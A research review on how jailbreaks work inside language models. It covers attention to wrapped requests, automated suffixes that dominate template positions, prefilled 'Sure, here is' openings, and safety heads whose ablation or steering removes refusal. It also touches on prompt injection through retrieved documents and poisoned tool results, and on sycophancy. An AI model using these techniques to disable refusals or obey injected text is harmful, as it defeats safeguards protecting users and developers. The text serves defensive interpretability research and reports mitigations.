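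Attention might still help to predict jailbreaks in other ways. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, trained a classifier that predicted well which wrapped requests Llama 3.1 8B would answer. But the classifier used attention to a few tokens they had inserted into the system prompt, so its success is weak evidence about attention to the request. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) reports another negative result, this time for images. The experiment placed a harmful request, written as text inside an image, among pictures that were relevant or unrelated to it, and measured the request's share of the attention on the image. Across 313 cases, changing the type of picture altered this share by less than 0.3 percentage points in both Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 4B, so a shift in attention could not explain why some types of image were more successful than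 others.

In their second experiment, Gautam and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B each reply 100 times to the same request in the same wrapper. Each model sometimes complied and sometimes refused. The prompt was identical every time, so each model's attention pattern just before it began replying was identical too. That pattern may affect how likely the model is to comply, but it can't explain why the model refused in one reply and complied in another.

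They then applied probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's internal values, after the first, third, fifth and tenth words or word pieces of each reply. In Llama and Gemma, the probes could often predict from the residual stream or the MLP outputs whether the reply would comply. Mistral's results were weaker, but its replies were also unevenly split between the two outcomes. The probes may partly have relied on what the model had already written, since a reply that opens with an apology is probably a refusal.

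### Small changes to attention and the removal of whole heads

In their third experiment, Gautam and colleagues changed the heads themselves, either adding a constant to selected attention scores or multiplying a head's output by 0.5, 1.5 or 2. Both changes had weak and inconsistent effects on how often the model complied, even in heads that had mattered when removed completely.

Removing heads had a much larger effect. The researchers chose the heads on one set of jailbreak prompts and tested them on another, where the model complied 74% of the time before any removal. Compliance fell most when they shortlisted heads by how much their output changed in size, then selected those whose removal had the largest effect. The model still behaved close to normally on harmless instructions, so it hadn't just started refusing everything.

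These results don't support the idea that the model complied because the heads attended too little to the request. Removing a head can't restore its attention to anything. If compliance falls when a head is removed, the head's output was helping the model comply, perhaps by copying instructions from the wrapper. Removal alone can't confirm where the head was copying from.

The weak effect of changing the attention scores also doesn't show that attention is unimportant in these heads. Halving a head's output had little effect too, even though removing it entirely worked. Both changes may have been too small, or the rest of the model may have compensated for them.

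Changing only some of a model's attention heads can work as a defence if the changes are coordinated. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defence that learns how much to strengthen or weaken the outputs of 20% of a model's heads, depending on each head's query, and reports that it outperforms existing defences. The defence leaves the heads' attention patterns as they are, so its success isn't evidence about whether the model attended too little to the harmful request.

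### Training a model to ignore the wrapper

Gautam and colleagues also tried to restore the attention pattern through training. Attention consistency training runs a model on a plain prompt and on the same prompt inside a wrapper, then penalises differences between the two attention patterns:

penalty = average of JSD(a_plain, a_wrapped)

Here a_plain and a_wrapped are one head's attention weights from one position, and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them. The average covers every layer, every head and every token that the two prompts share. The plain pattern comes from the original model and stays fixed, so training pushes the wrapped pattern towards it.

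They trained five models this way, separately for jailbreaks and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's suggestion even when it is wrong. The table shows results before and after training, measured on prompts not used in training. The sycophancy column shows how many percentage points a suggestion added to the share of answers that agreed with it. The other columns show the percentage of harmful prompts the model answered, out of 100 from each of three collections.

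| Model | Sycophancy | ClearHarm | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.6 → 0.9 | 51 → 23 | 42 → 11 | 32 → 21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.7 → 0.8 | 49 → 24 | 34 → 14 | 29 → 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 → 0.5 | 35 → 31 | 19 → 17 | 31 → 27 |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.2 → 0.1 | 6 → 27 | 2 → 22 | 5 → 25 |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.9 → 0.4 | 36 → 30 | 20 → 18 | 17 → 25 |

Sycophancy on this test almost disappeared in every model, though on another sycophancy benchmark the average rate of agreement fell only from 90% to 84%. Both Gemma models improved a lot on two of the three jailbreak collections, while Llama's changes were small enough to be due to chance. Qwen3 4B, which had refused nearly everything, began answering many more harmful prompts.

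Training Qwen3 4B to keep the plain attention pattern made it less safe, which shouldn't have happened if losing that pattern caused compliance. The model complied so rarely that it had only 65 suitable training prompts, so the result may be due more to the training than to attention. But it shows that the training can change refusals in ways the lost-attention explanation doesn't predict.

The gains don't establish the cause either. In the jailbreak runs, training adjusted both the matrices that determine where heads attend and those that determine what they copy. Attention in later layers also depends on the vectors that earlier layers produce, so a model can match the plain pattern by changing how it represents the request.

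Results from two related methods suggest that attention isn't a special target. One method matches the residual stream across plain and wrapped prompts, and the other matches values inside the MLPs. On the sycophancy test in the table, they reduced the effect of suggestions to 4% and 19% of its original size, compared with 2% for attention matching. In Gemma 3 4B, all three methods moved the attention outputs of a middle layer in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.75, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't produce this shared direction. Gautam and colleagues also took one residual stream vector from the model trained with residual stream matching and copied it into the original model. On prompts where training had corrected a sycophantic answer, this recovered 78% of the gain in accuracy.

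A cleaner counterexample is an attack that supplies the opening words of the model's reply, which come after the prompt. Tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so, as Gautam and colleagues point out, the attack leaves every attention pattern within the prompt unchanged. Yet it raised compliance by 52 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 36 in Gemma 3 27B. Attention to the request may still fall as the model writes, but a jailbreak can succeed without any loss of attention before the reply.

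### Raising attention to harmful text in guard models

The clearest evidence that more attention to harmful text can change a decision comes from guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe for another model. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid harmful passages in Wikipedia text and increased the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. On average, 13 guard models caught 76% of the harmful passages at the shortest length and 25% at the longest. When copies of the harmful passage filled the same space instead, the share caught fell only from 85% to 68%. The drop in the first test therefore came mainly from the shrinking proportion of harmful text, and less from length itself.

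In the six models Chen and colleagues examined internally, the attention weight on the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value. They then kept the text fixed and multiplied that weight by 2, 4 or 8 in the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured the harmful passage over the filler. Detection was 47.8% before the change and rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 percentage points, respectively. The same change in an equal number of random heads had almost no effect.

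The causal claim requires this kind of intervention, and the effect grew as attention increased, but it was modest. Even the largest increase in attention recovered little more than a quarter of the 22.5-point gain in detection that came from showing the models only the harmful passage. The random heads are also an imperfect control, because multiplying a tiny weight by 8 moves much less attention than multiplying a larger one. Since this test used only harmful passages, it can't show whether extra attention would also make the models flag harmless ones.

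Chen and colleagues turned the finding into a defence that sharpens attention in the selected heads without needing the location of the harmful passage. On their main benchmark, F1 for unsafe text rose from 0.65 to 0.76, but the false alarm rate also rose, from 17% to 22%. False alarms fell on two other benchmarks.

A guard model that overlooks a passage in a long article has a different problem from a chat model that answers a request inside a role-play scene, because the article is only filler while the scene gives the model a reason to comply. For jailbreaks of chat models, the evidence supports only the first of the diagnosis's four claims, that the attention pattern changes. Evidence that the change predicts compliance is conflicting, and no experiment covered here isolates it as the cause or shows that restoring attention reliably restores refusal. However, the attention weight that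 the request loses must go to other tokens, and much of it goes to the wrapper. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore intervened on the information the model takes from the added text.

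## Did added text take control of the start of the answer?

Hu and colleagues attribute jailbreaks to the model losing information from the request. A rival explanation is that information from the added text reaches the last positions before the reply, or the reply's first words, and changes what follows.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether suffixes act through the template positions, the few formatting tokens between the user's text and the model's reply. A suffix here is a string of about 20 mostly unreadable tokens, found by an automated search and placed after the harmful request. Safety failures could plausibly start at the template positions, since Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that many chat models depend heavily on information gathered there when they refuse or comply.

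### Blocking the route and supplying it

Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 2B. A classifier graded each reply from 0 to 1 by how good a harmful answer it was. Ben-Tov and colleagues counted grades of at least 0.65 as successful jailbreaks and grades of at most 0.35 as failures.

They took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and used attention knockout in every layer to block attention to the suffix from one group of later positions at a time. Nearly all the jailbreaks failed when they blocked it from the template positions, but only a few failed when they blocked it from the opening words of the reply.

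This result follows partly from how a transformer works. The request comes before the suffix, so the vectors at the request's positions contain nothing from the suffix. If the template positions can't attend to the suffix either, the model computes the first word of its reply almost as if the suffix weren't there, apart from a gap in the position numbering. A model that refuses the bare request should then begin to refuse. Less predictably, the jailbreak almost always failed even though the rest of the reply could still attend to the suffix directly.

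The template positions pass on more than the first word of the reply. A reply that begins with an apology rarely turns into compliance, so the researchers tested whether the suffix worked only by producing an agreeable first word. When they started the replies themselves with spaces, punctuation or the word "Sure", blocking the route still made nearly all the jailbreaks fail. Even when they supplied a full agreeable opening, blocking the route stopped more than 60% of the successful jailbreaks for most suffixes.

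They also tried to make failed prompts work. For 300 pairs of prompts with the same request, one that had worked and one that had failed, they copied the attention outputs at the template positions from the working prompt into the failed one. Most of the failed prompts then worked, and extending the patch to the first few tokens of the reply helped a little more.

The patch copies everything the heads gathered at the template positions, including the little they took from the request. It shows that the state at these positions is usually enough for compliance, but it can't separate the effect of what the suffix added from the effect of the heads taking less from the request. The knockout is ambiguous in the same way, because it also shifts weight onto the request.

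### Measuring what the suffix contributes

To measure how much the template positions take from each part of the prompt, Ben-Tov and colleagues used contributions instead of raw weights. Their dominance score for a group of tokens T, at the last template position in one layer, is

dominance(T) = (c_T · y) / ‖y‖²

where c_T is the sum of the group's contributions over all heads and y is the layer's total attention output at that position. The scores of all the tokens sum to 1.

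Suppose only the suffix and the request contribute to the output, with contributions of (3, 1) and (1, −1). The output is (4, 0), so the suffix scores 12/16, or 0.75, and the request scores 0.25. If the contributions were (5, 0) and (−1, 0), the output would be the same, but the suffix would score 1.25 and the request −0.25, because the request's contribution now points in the opposite direction to the output. The attention rate would not show this opposition because it doesn't measure what the heads copy, and a contribution norm would not show it because it doesn't measure direction.

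On 30 harmful requests, the researchers compared six kinds of suffix, including random text, irrelevant facts, instructions about style and handwritten demands for cooperation. In the upper half of the layers, the suffixes from the automated search contributed on average more than 1.5 times as much as the other kinds, while the request's contribution shrank. In one example, the request's influence began to fade after about the seventh layer, and the suffix dominated after about the fifteenth.

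Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests. The rank correlation was 0.55 across 350 suffixes in Gemma, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62, and 0.62 across 100 suffixes in Qwen2.5 1.5B. The correlation in Gemma persisted when the researchers measured dominance only on prompts the model had refused. A suffix can therefore dominate the template positions and still fail on a particular request, so the score predicts a suffix's general performance better than it predicts any single reply.

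The score also measures influence on the layer's attention output regardless of that output's later effects, so a suffix could dominate with content unrelated to refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open which directions the suffix strengthens and what role the MLPs play.

### Weakening the largest contributions

If a suffix works by dominating the template positions, weakening the largest contributions there should stop it. Ben-Tov and colleagues took the contributions from the user's text to those positions, selected the 1% with the highest attention weights, and shrank them to a tenth of their size. They didn't need to know which tokens belonged to the suffix. The table shows results before and after the change. Ordinary answers are again scored by how often a judge preferred them to an older model's, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

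| Model | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Ordinary answers preferred | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60% → 9% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60% → 16% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 24% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

All three models start at 60% because the researchers chose the 1,500 test prompts for each model to give that rate. The models always picked the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the fall.

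This result helps separate the two diagnoses. Knockout acts before the softmax, so it returns attention weight to the request. The mitigation acts after the softmax and returns none, yet most of the jailbreaks stopped working. This suggests the jailbreaks depended on what the template positions received from the suffix, not only on attention the request had lost. The separation isn't complete, because shrinking the suffix's contribution also makes the request's contribution relatively larger.

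The case would have been stronger with a matched control that weakened a different 1% of the contributions. SmoothLLM stops many jailbreaks by changing the prompt at random, so these suffixes may be fragile, and the control might also have stopped some of them. The two tests of ordinary ability also barely measure over-refusal, which would show up mainly on harmless requests that sound harmful.

### Replies that begin with an imposed opening

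The added text can also come after the prompt. The attack that Gautam and colleagues used supplies the first words of the reply, such as "Sure, here is". Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied why this works. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the opening lowered the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

The opening comes after the request, so it can't have changed how the model processed the request. The cause must be in how the model computes the reply.

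Kwon tested whether the reply continues to depend on attention to the opening. For the first nine generated tokens, Kwon blocked attention to the opening in all layers and heads. As a control, Kwon blocked attention to the same number of other prompt tokens, chosen for each prompt so that their total attention weight was close to the opening's. Blocking a random stretch of text would have moved too much weight, because the opening received only about 8% of the attention from the nine generated tokens and attention sinks received far more.

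| Attention blocked | Refusals | Replies with harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% |
| Early tokens to the opening | 24% | 18% |
| Early tokens to other text of equal weight | 1% | 50% |
| Later tokens to the opening | 4% | 53% |
| All generated tokens to the opening | 29% | 3% |

Blocking early attention to the opening raised refusals by 21 percentage points more than the control did (95% confidence interval: 12 to 30). This comparison uses one selection of control tokens, which gave 3% refusals, while the table averages three selections. Both interventions shift about the same amount of attention weight to other tokens, so that shift can't explain the difference. On 24 harmless requests, the same block raised refusals only from 0% to 4%. Results were similar in Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), where refusals rose to 25%, compared with 1% for the control.

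Blocking attention to the opening still restores refusal only partially. When Kwon blocked it throughout the reply, harmful content almost disappeared, but refusals reached only 29%. At least two-thirds of the replies therefore neither refused nor gave harmful content. The experiment also can't show how compliance begins, because the model computes its first new token at the last position of the opening, before any of the blocked attention takes place.

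### The same dependence without safety training

The opening might have been suppressing a safety mechanism, which the block then released. Or the block might only have disrupted the model's general tendency to continue a text the way it began. To distinguish these explanations, Kwon repeated the experiment on the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has had no safety training and doesn't refuse.

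The base model depended on the opening too. Blocking early attention to it reduced the share of replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the share fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% for the control. Attention to the opening therefore does affect the rest of the reply, but this effect isn't specific to safety. The same dependence presumably keeps a recipe or a poem consistent with its first line.

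Safety training seems mainly to affect what happens once the route is blocked. Kwon found that words that open a refusal received 24% of the probability the block took from the compliant continuation in the chat model, and 3% in the base model. This is evidence of a learned tendency to refuse, but it doesn't show whether the opening had been actively suppressing that tendency.

The dependence is general, but training can make it less harmful. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a training method on five models, imposing answer openings of 5 to 25 tokens. In three of the models, attacks succeeded at most 5.5% of the time at every opening length, though the benefit varied across models.

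### A patch that restored refusal for the wrong reason

Kwon also tried to restore refusal by replacing the vector at the start of the reply with an average vector from harmful requests. The refusal rate rose to 97–100%, depending on the layer. This looked like strong evidence that the opening had cut the reply off from the model's recognition of harm, and that the replacement had restored the connection.

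Kwon then used an average vector from harmless requests instead, and refusals rose just as much. The patch had worked by disrupting the agreeable continuation, and the model then defaulted to refusing. The original result would not have revealed this, since the recovery was almost perfect.

A narrower patch did better against its control. Kwon added only a harm direction at the positions of the reply. This is the direction in the model's vectors that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding it raised refusals to 48%, compared with an average of 14% for 24 random directions of the same length. Individual random directions gave between 0 and 60%, so just one of them would have been an unreliable control. Adding the harm direction over the first half of the reply restored as many refusals as adding it everywhere, while adding it over the second half did little even at double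 strength.

The most effective patch added the average difference between the model's state early in an ordinary refusal and its state early in a compliant reply. Refusals rose to 74% on requests that Kwon hadn't used to compute the difference, while a random vector of the same length restored no refusals. The patch raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%, so the outcome must still have depended partly on the request, not just on any refusal wording the vector carried.

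*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* reports a similar false lead. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection, in which text in the prompt tells a model to ignore its developer's instructions. They hid the injected text in retrieved documents and looked at cases where Qwen3 4B had complied with it. Replacing the vector at the last prompt position with an average from runs that had resisted made the model resist in 43% of these cases, but a random change of the same size had the same success rate. With an average taken from plainer attacks, the rate was about 95% on a smaller set of prompts. Whether a patch appears to work can therefore depend on what is copied in.

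### What a heatmap would have missed

An attention heatmap would have understated the effect of the imposed opening. The early tokens gave it only about 8% of their attention, much less than they gave to the sinks, but blocking it removed almost two-thirds of the harmful content. Blocking other text that received the same weight removed almost none. Raw weights were more informative for the suffixes. Ben-Tov and colleagues used them to choose which contributions to shrink, and the highest weights on a suffix correlated with the number of requests it worked on. But the weights alone couldn't have shown that the jailbreaks needed the route to the template positions and seldom needed the other routes.

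These diagnoses also led to predictions that could have failed. Each specified where the information came from, which positions received it and what should happen without it, so the researchers could block a different source or different receiving positions for comparison. The explanation "the model didn't look at the request" doesn't specify such a comparison.

Heatmaps of a single layer can also miss signal from earlier layers, as the work of Wen and colleagues on openly stated injections shows. Replacing the whole vector at the last prompt position, in a layer two-thirds of the way through Qwen3 4B, reversed about 90% of the cases in which the model had followed the injected text. Replacing only what attention added in that layer reversed 21%, and so did replacing only what the MLP added. Most of the signal had built up in earlier layers, so the attention patterns in the layer where patching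 worked best would not have shown an analyst where most of it came from.

### Where the evidence stops

The results for suffixes may not extend to other jailbreaks. People use handwritten demands for cooperation as jailbreaks, but the ones tested had much lower dominance than the suffixes from the automated search. Ben-Tov and colleagues didn't test the route in role-play scenes. Kwon's argument that the reading of the request stays the same applies only when the added text comes after the request, because a role-play scene placed before it can change how the model represents every word of the request.

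Most of the detailed experiments also used models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. When Kwon tested the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B, the opening was less effective to begin with, and blocking attention to it didn't restore refusals, which went from 24% to 20%. But harmful content fell from 16% to zero, compared with 23% for the control.

That disagreement also shows the weakness of scoring refusals by a fixed list of phrases, as Kwon did. Judged by the list alone, the block would seem to have had no effect in the larger model. The list worked well for replies without any intervention. In a sample of 50 replies to the imposed opening, Kwon scored 48 as non-refusals using the list, and confirmed by reading that 45 of those contained harmful content. But after the harm-direction patch, many replies that the list didn't count as refusals were harmless evasions, so it understated how often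 the model had behaved safely.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from a larger commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4. The model refused less than 25% of the time when its reply began with 100 tokens of harmful text. When the researchers interrupted the reply by repeating the formatting tokens that start the model's turn, refusals rose above 95%, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. This fits the view that template positions matter for refusal, because the inserted tokens can gather information from the request and from the harmful text so far. But inserting them changes the text as well as the attention, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

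Patching worked least well in models that reason before they answer or that work as agents. Wen and colleagues could reverse most failures in ordinary chat models by patching one position, but when Qwen3 4B wrote out its reasoning first, patching the best layer reversed only 21%. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the best result was 6%, against 4% for a random change. In tests where an agent read a poisoned tool result and then acted, patching was no better than a random change at any layer. Wen and colleagues suggest that the response of such a model is determined over many generated tokens, so there would be no single position just before the answer where added text could take control.

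## Do a few attention heads carry refusal?

The experiments on suffixes and imposed openings blocked attention in every head at once, so they can show that a route matters but not which heads carry it. Other researchers have looked for safety heads, the attention heads on which refusal depends most. If refusal depended mostly on a few heads, an analyst could check only those heads' attention patterns. Some studies report that changing between one and eight heads makes a model answer most of the requests it used to refuse. Another study removed up to 20 heads with almost no effect. These studies differ in how they choose the heads and what they do to them.

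### How researchers choose the heads

One approach is to disable each head and see what changes. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, compare the model's probabilities for the next word with and without head h. They call the result the Safety Head Important Score, or Ships:

Ships(h) = KL(p ‖ p₋ₕ)

Here p stands for the intact model's probabilities after a harmful request, and p₋ₕ for its probabilities with the head disabled. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The method doesn't need the model to write out its answers, so it took about 6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 850 hours for methods that need full answers.

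Ships ranks the heads separately for each request. To find heads that matter across a whole collection, Zhou and colleagues take the top layer's vectors for all the requests and extract the main patterns of variation among them. They disable a head, extract the patterns again, and add up the angles between the old patterns and the new ones. Their search algorithm, Sahara, uses this sum to build a group of heads. It picks the head with the largest effect, keeps that head disabled while testing every other head, adds the one that now has the largest effect, and repeats this up to about five times. Because it starts with single heads, Sahara could miss a pair in which each head compensates when the other is disabled.

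A second approach looks at what a head writes. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, use the refusal direction r, which is the average vector for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Their score is the length of the part of the head's output oₕ that lies along this direction:

s(h) = |oₕ · r| / ‖r‖

*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, uses a related score that measures how much a head's output favours a word that opens a refusal over one that opens a compliant answer. The score is positive if the head favours refusal and negative if it favours compliance. Huang and colleagues drop the sign, so they rank a head that pushes hard against refusal as high as one that pushes equally hard for it.

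The third approach looks at where a head attends. It adds up the attention weights on a chosen set of tokens S, such as the request or the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of the input), and averages the sum over the positions i of interest:

attention score(h) = average over i of Σⱼ aᵢⱼ, for j in S

These rules can disagree completely. In the invented example below, the model's first word either refuses or complies, and the intact model refuses with 95% probability.

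| Head | Attention to the request | Output along the refusal direction | Chance of refusal without the head | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.2 | 94% | 0.001 |
| B | 0.10 | 3.0 | 90% | 0.017 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.5 | 40% | 0.70 |
| D | 0.20 | −2.0 | 99.99% | 0.26 |

Ranking heads by attention puts head A first, although A might only be copying details that the model would need for an answer. Ranking them by how much they write along the refusal direction puts B first, but when B is removed, other heads make up for most of the loss. Ships puts C first because later layers depend on what it writes, even though it writes little along the refusal direction. Head D works against refusal but still comes second under both Ships and the score of Huang and colleagues, because neither score distinguishes heads that promote refusal from heads that oppose it. Zhou and colleagues argue that a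 model's refusals are so uniform that any change in its probabilities suggests a shift towards complying, but that assumption fails for heads like D.

### Flattening a head's attention or shrinking its output

Zhou and colleagues disabled heads in two ways. They either made all the weights in a head's attention pattern equal, or left the pattern alone and shrank the head's output to almost nothing.

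Flattening the one head that Ships chose for each request raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 7B answered from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna 7B, which other developers trained from the same base model, it rose from 27% to 55%. Zhou and colleagues also flattened each of Llama 2's 1,024 heads in turn, and most had a negligible effect. This test works much like a control with random heads.

The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of 100 harmful requests that Llama 2 answered.

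| Heads chosen for | Change | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole collection | Pattern flattened | +63 | +68 | +72 | +70 | +66 |
| The whole collection | Output shrunk | +1 | +2 | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Each request | Pattern flattened | +66 | +28 | +33 | +48 | +56 |
| Each request | Output shrunk | +7 | +20 | +32 | +24 | +28 |

Removing the output of heads chosen on the whole collection did little damage, but flattening their attention patterns did a lot. One possible explanation is that a missing signal disrupts later layers less than a misleading one. A flattened head still writes an average over all positions, which later layers may respond to as if nothing were wrong. Another explanation is that the rows describe different heads. When Zhou and colleagues ranked heads by each kind of change, the two top-ten lists had almost no heads in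 common.

Flattening changes only where a head attends, so this is good evidence that a few attention patterns can matter for refusal. It doesn't show that the effect comes from attention to the request, since flattening also changes the weight on the system prompt, the formatting and everything else.

Zhou and colleagues also replaced the attention parameters of the safety-trained Llama 2 with those of its base model, which had never learned to refuse, and changed nothing else. The resulting model was nearly as safe as the safety-trained one. Safety training therefore doesn't seem to have created these heads. They may gather information that the base model already gathered for other purposes, and the parts that training did change may turn it into a refusal.

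### Removing one to three heads, with a control

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, also worked with Llama 2 7B, but they set the heads' outputs to zero. They studied a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue a text. To find the most influential heads, they copied each head's output from a run where the model complied into one where it refused. They then zeroed the top ten heads one at a time. If compliance rose, they called the head a safety head, and if compliance fell, a continuation head. The table shows the percentage of the 520 jailbreak prompts that the model answered.

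| Heads removed | None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety heads | 16.0 | 20.8 | 27.1 | 34.0 |
| Continuation heads | 16.0 | 14.8 | 13.5 | 11.2 |
| Random heads | 16.0 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 |

The random heads had almost no effect, and two smaller collections showed the same pattern. The chosen heads clearly affect refusal but don't account for most of it. With three safety heads removed, the model still didn't comply with 66% of the prompts, down from 84%. These figures may somewhat overstate the heads' effect, because Deng and colleagues sorted the heads by their effect on the same collections.

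Altering a single attention head raised compliance by 60 percentage points in Zhou and colleagues' study and by about 5 in Deng and colleagues' study of the same model. Much of this gap disappears when we compare similar interventions. Deng and colleagues removed the heads' output, and when Zhou and colleagues shrank the output of one head, compliance rose by only 1 to 7 points.

Amplifying the continuation heads had a much larger effect than removing them. When Deng and colleagues multiplied the output of three of them by 5, the model answered 64.2% of the prompts. A head that the model can largely do without may therefore still have a strong influence when amplified. By contrast, amplifying three safety heads lowered the share of prompts answered to 4.4%, a smaller change than removing them had caused.

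Safety heads may also have different functions in different models. Deng and colleagues had the models only classify requests as harmful or not. Removing the safety heads lowered the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 recognised from 89.0% to 51.5%. The share stayed at 97.1% in Qwen2.5 7B, so its safety heads seem to affect whether it refuses but not whether it can recognise a harmful request.

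### Heads that a jailbreak suppresses

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for heads whose behaviour changes when a jailbreak succeeds. For each head, they traced the refusal direction backwards through the matrices that determine what the head copies, to find the direction in its output that would add to refusal. They then measured the head's output along that direction for harmless requests, for harmful requests that the model refused, and for the same harmful requests inside successful jailbreaks. Because successful jailbreaks were rare, of roughly 10,000 attempts, only 176 in Llama 3 8B and 378 in Llama 2 7B gave them a usable pair of a refused request and its jailbroken version.

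Among the 416 Llama 3 heads examined, 118 responded differently to harmful and harmless requests. The jailbreaks weakened this signal in 21 of them, strengthened it in 17 and left it much the same in 80.

To test the weakened heads, Yin, Han and Li gave the models ordinary harmful requests and pushed the heads' outputs away from refusal. Pushing 8 heads raised compliance from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama 3 and 81.6% in Llama 2. Pushing all the weakened heads raised it to 99.5% and 83.7%. When they applied the same kind of push to the same number of random heads, compliance was 4.0% and 10.2%.

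This is the most striking result for a small set of heads, but it comes from adding a signal against refusal, not from removing the heads' normal output. It shows that intervening at these heads is an effective way to oppose refusal. The model might still refuse if the same heads produced no output at all. The comparison with random heads makes general fragility an unlikely explanation, though the control may not be perfectly matched, because the size of each push depended on the length of that head's own direction. Yin, Han and Li claim only that suppressing these heads is enough to produce jailbreak-like behaviour, not that real jailbreaks always work this way.

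Other heads continued to carry a harm signal during successful jailbreaks. When Yin, Han and Li suppressed the 17 heads whose signal had grown, refusal-related activity in the middle layers fell by 14%, and by 18% in the matching test in Llama 2. These heads therefore account for part of the remaining signal, but most of it comes from other sources.

Yin, Han and Li also divided each head's signal among the tokens it came from, by combining the attention weights with what the head copied along its refusal direction. The request's tokens contributed about equally in the weakened and strengthened heads, but the wrapper's tokens lowered the signal by about 1.5 standard deviations in the typical weakened head and raised it by about as much in the typical strengthened one. The researchers had sorted the heads by the direction of the change, so the two groups had to differ, but the difference could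 have come from the request's tokens instead. In these heads, then, the jailbreak seems to have worked mainly through what they copied from the wrapper, which a heatmap of the attention weight on the request would not have shown.

### Heads that work against refusal

Removing heads can also make a model refuse more often. Yin, Leong and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a probe to estimate, from the vector at each position, how likely the model was to refuse. In several models with weak safety training, the estimate rose during the reasoning and stayed high, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed formatting that closes the reasoning. They call this drop the refusal cliff. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop.

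Yin, Leong and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by passing each head's output at the drop through the probe separately. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the estimate. Removing 3% of these heads reduced harmful answers to below 10%, although the paper doesn't make clear whether the 3% is of all the model's heads or only of those identified this way.

The main experiments don't include a comparison with random heads. Harmful answers could also fall because removing heads damages the model and makes it write nonsense. Yin, Leong and colleagues avoided removing more heads in the tests with full answers because the text might have become incoherent. They list self-repair as one reason removing heads is a limited remedy, and in the end they used the cliff to choose training data. Fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the largest drop reduced harmful answers in two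 models from 19–38% to 3–6%.

### Spreading refusal over more heads

Huang and colleagues removed far more heads. For each of 50 harmful requests, they ranked the heads by their output along the refusal direction and removed the highest-ranked ones. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, harmful answers became much more common after they removed a few dozen heads. They don't report removing random heads for comparison, which matters more when removing 50 heads than when removing one. With around 200 heads removed, the models wrote very short or incoherent replies, and 46% of Qwen 7B's replies opened by asking what the user meant, neither refusing nor complying.

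They concluded that refusal is concentrated in too few heads and tried to train the model to spread it across more. They trained the model to refuse 256 harmful instructions, switching off a random half of its heads at every step so that it couldn't rely on particular ones. They kept all the heads on when training on ordinary instructions. After this training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as they removed heads.

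The training also made the models more resistant to jailbreaks. Before training, four kinds of attack produced harmful answers to 38 to 100% of requests, depending on the model and the attack. After training, the figure was 2% or less in three of the models and about 1 to 21% in the fourth. On a test of over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the models refused changed by less than 3 percentage points. But Huang and colleagues compare the trained models with the originals, not with models given the same extra training with every head switched on, so the additional refusal examples could account for some of the improvement.

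### Searches that found no small set

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) used an optimisation procedure to choose which parts of Llama 3.1 8B to switch off. Restricted to attention heads, the procedure switched off 8.9% of them, or about 91. The model then answered 60% of harmful requests, up from less than 1%, but its accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 69.7% to 59.3%. Restricted to individual neurons, the procedure switched off 0.32% of them. The model then answered 96% of harmful requests, and its MMLU accuracy fell only to 64.2%. A head may be too coarse a unit for isolating refusal in this model, though the procedure might also have missed a better set of heads.

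Yu and colleagues also tested the reverse, keeping 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons and switching off the rest. The model gave no harmful answers, which they take as evidence that these parts are enough for refusal. But a model with nearly everything switched off can hardly write a harmful answer. They recognise this problem in another experiment, where an attack's success rate fell to 0% because the model had collapsed.

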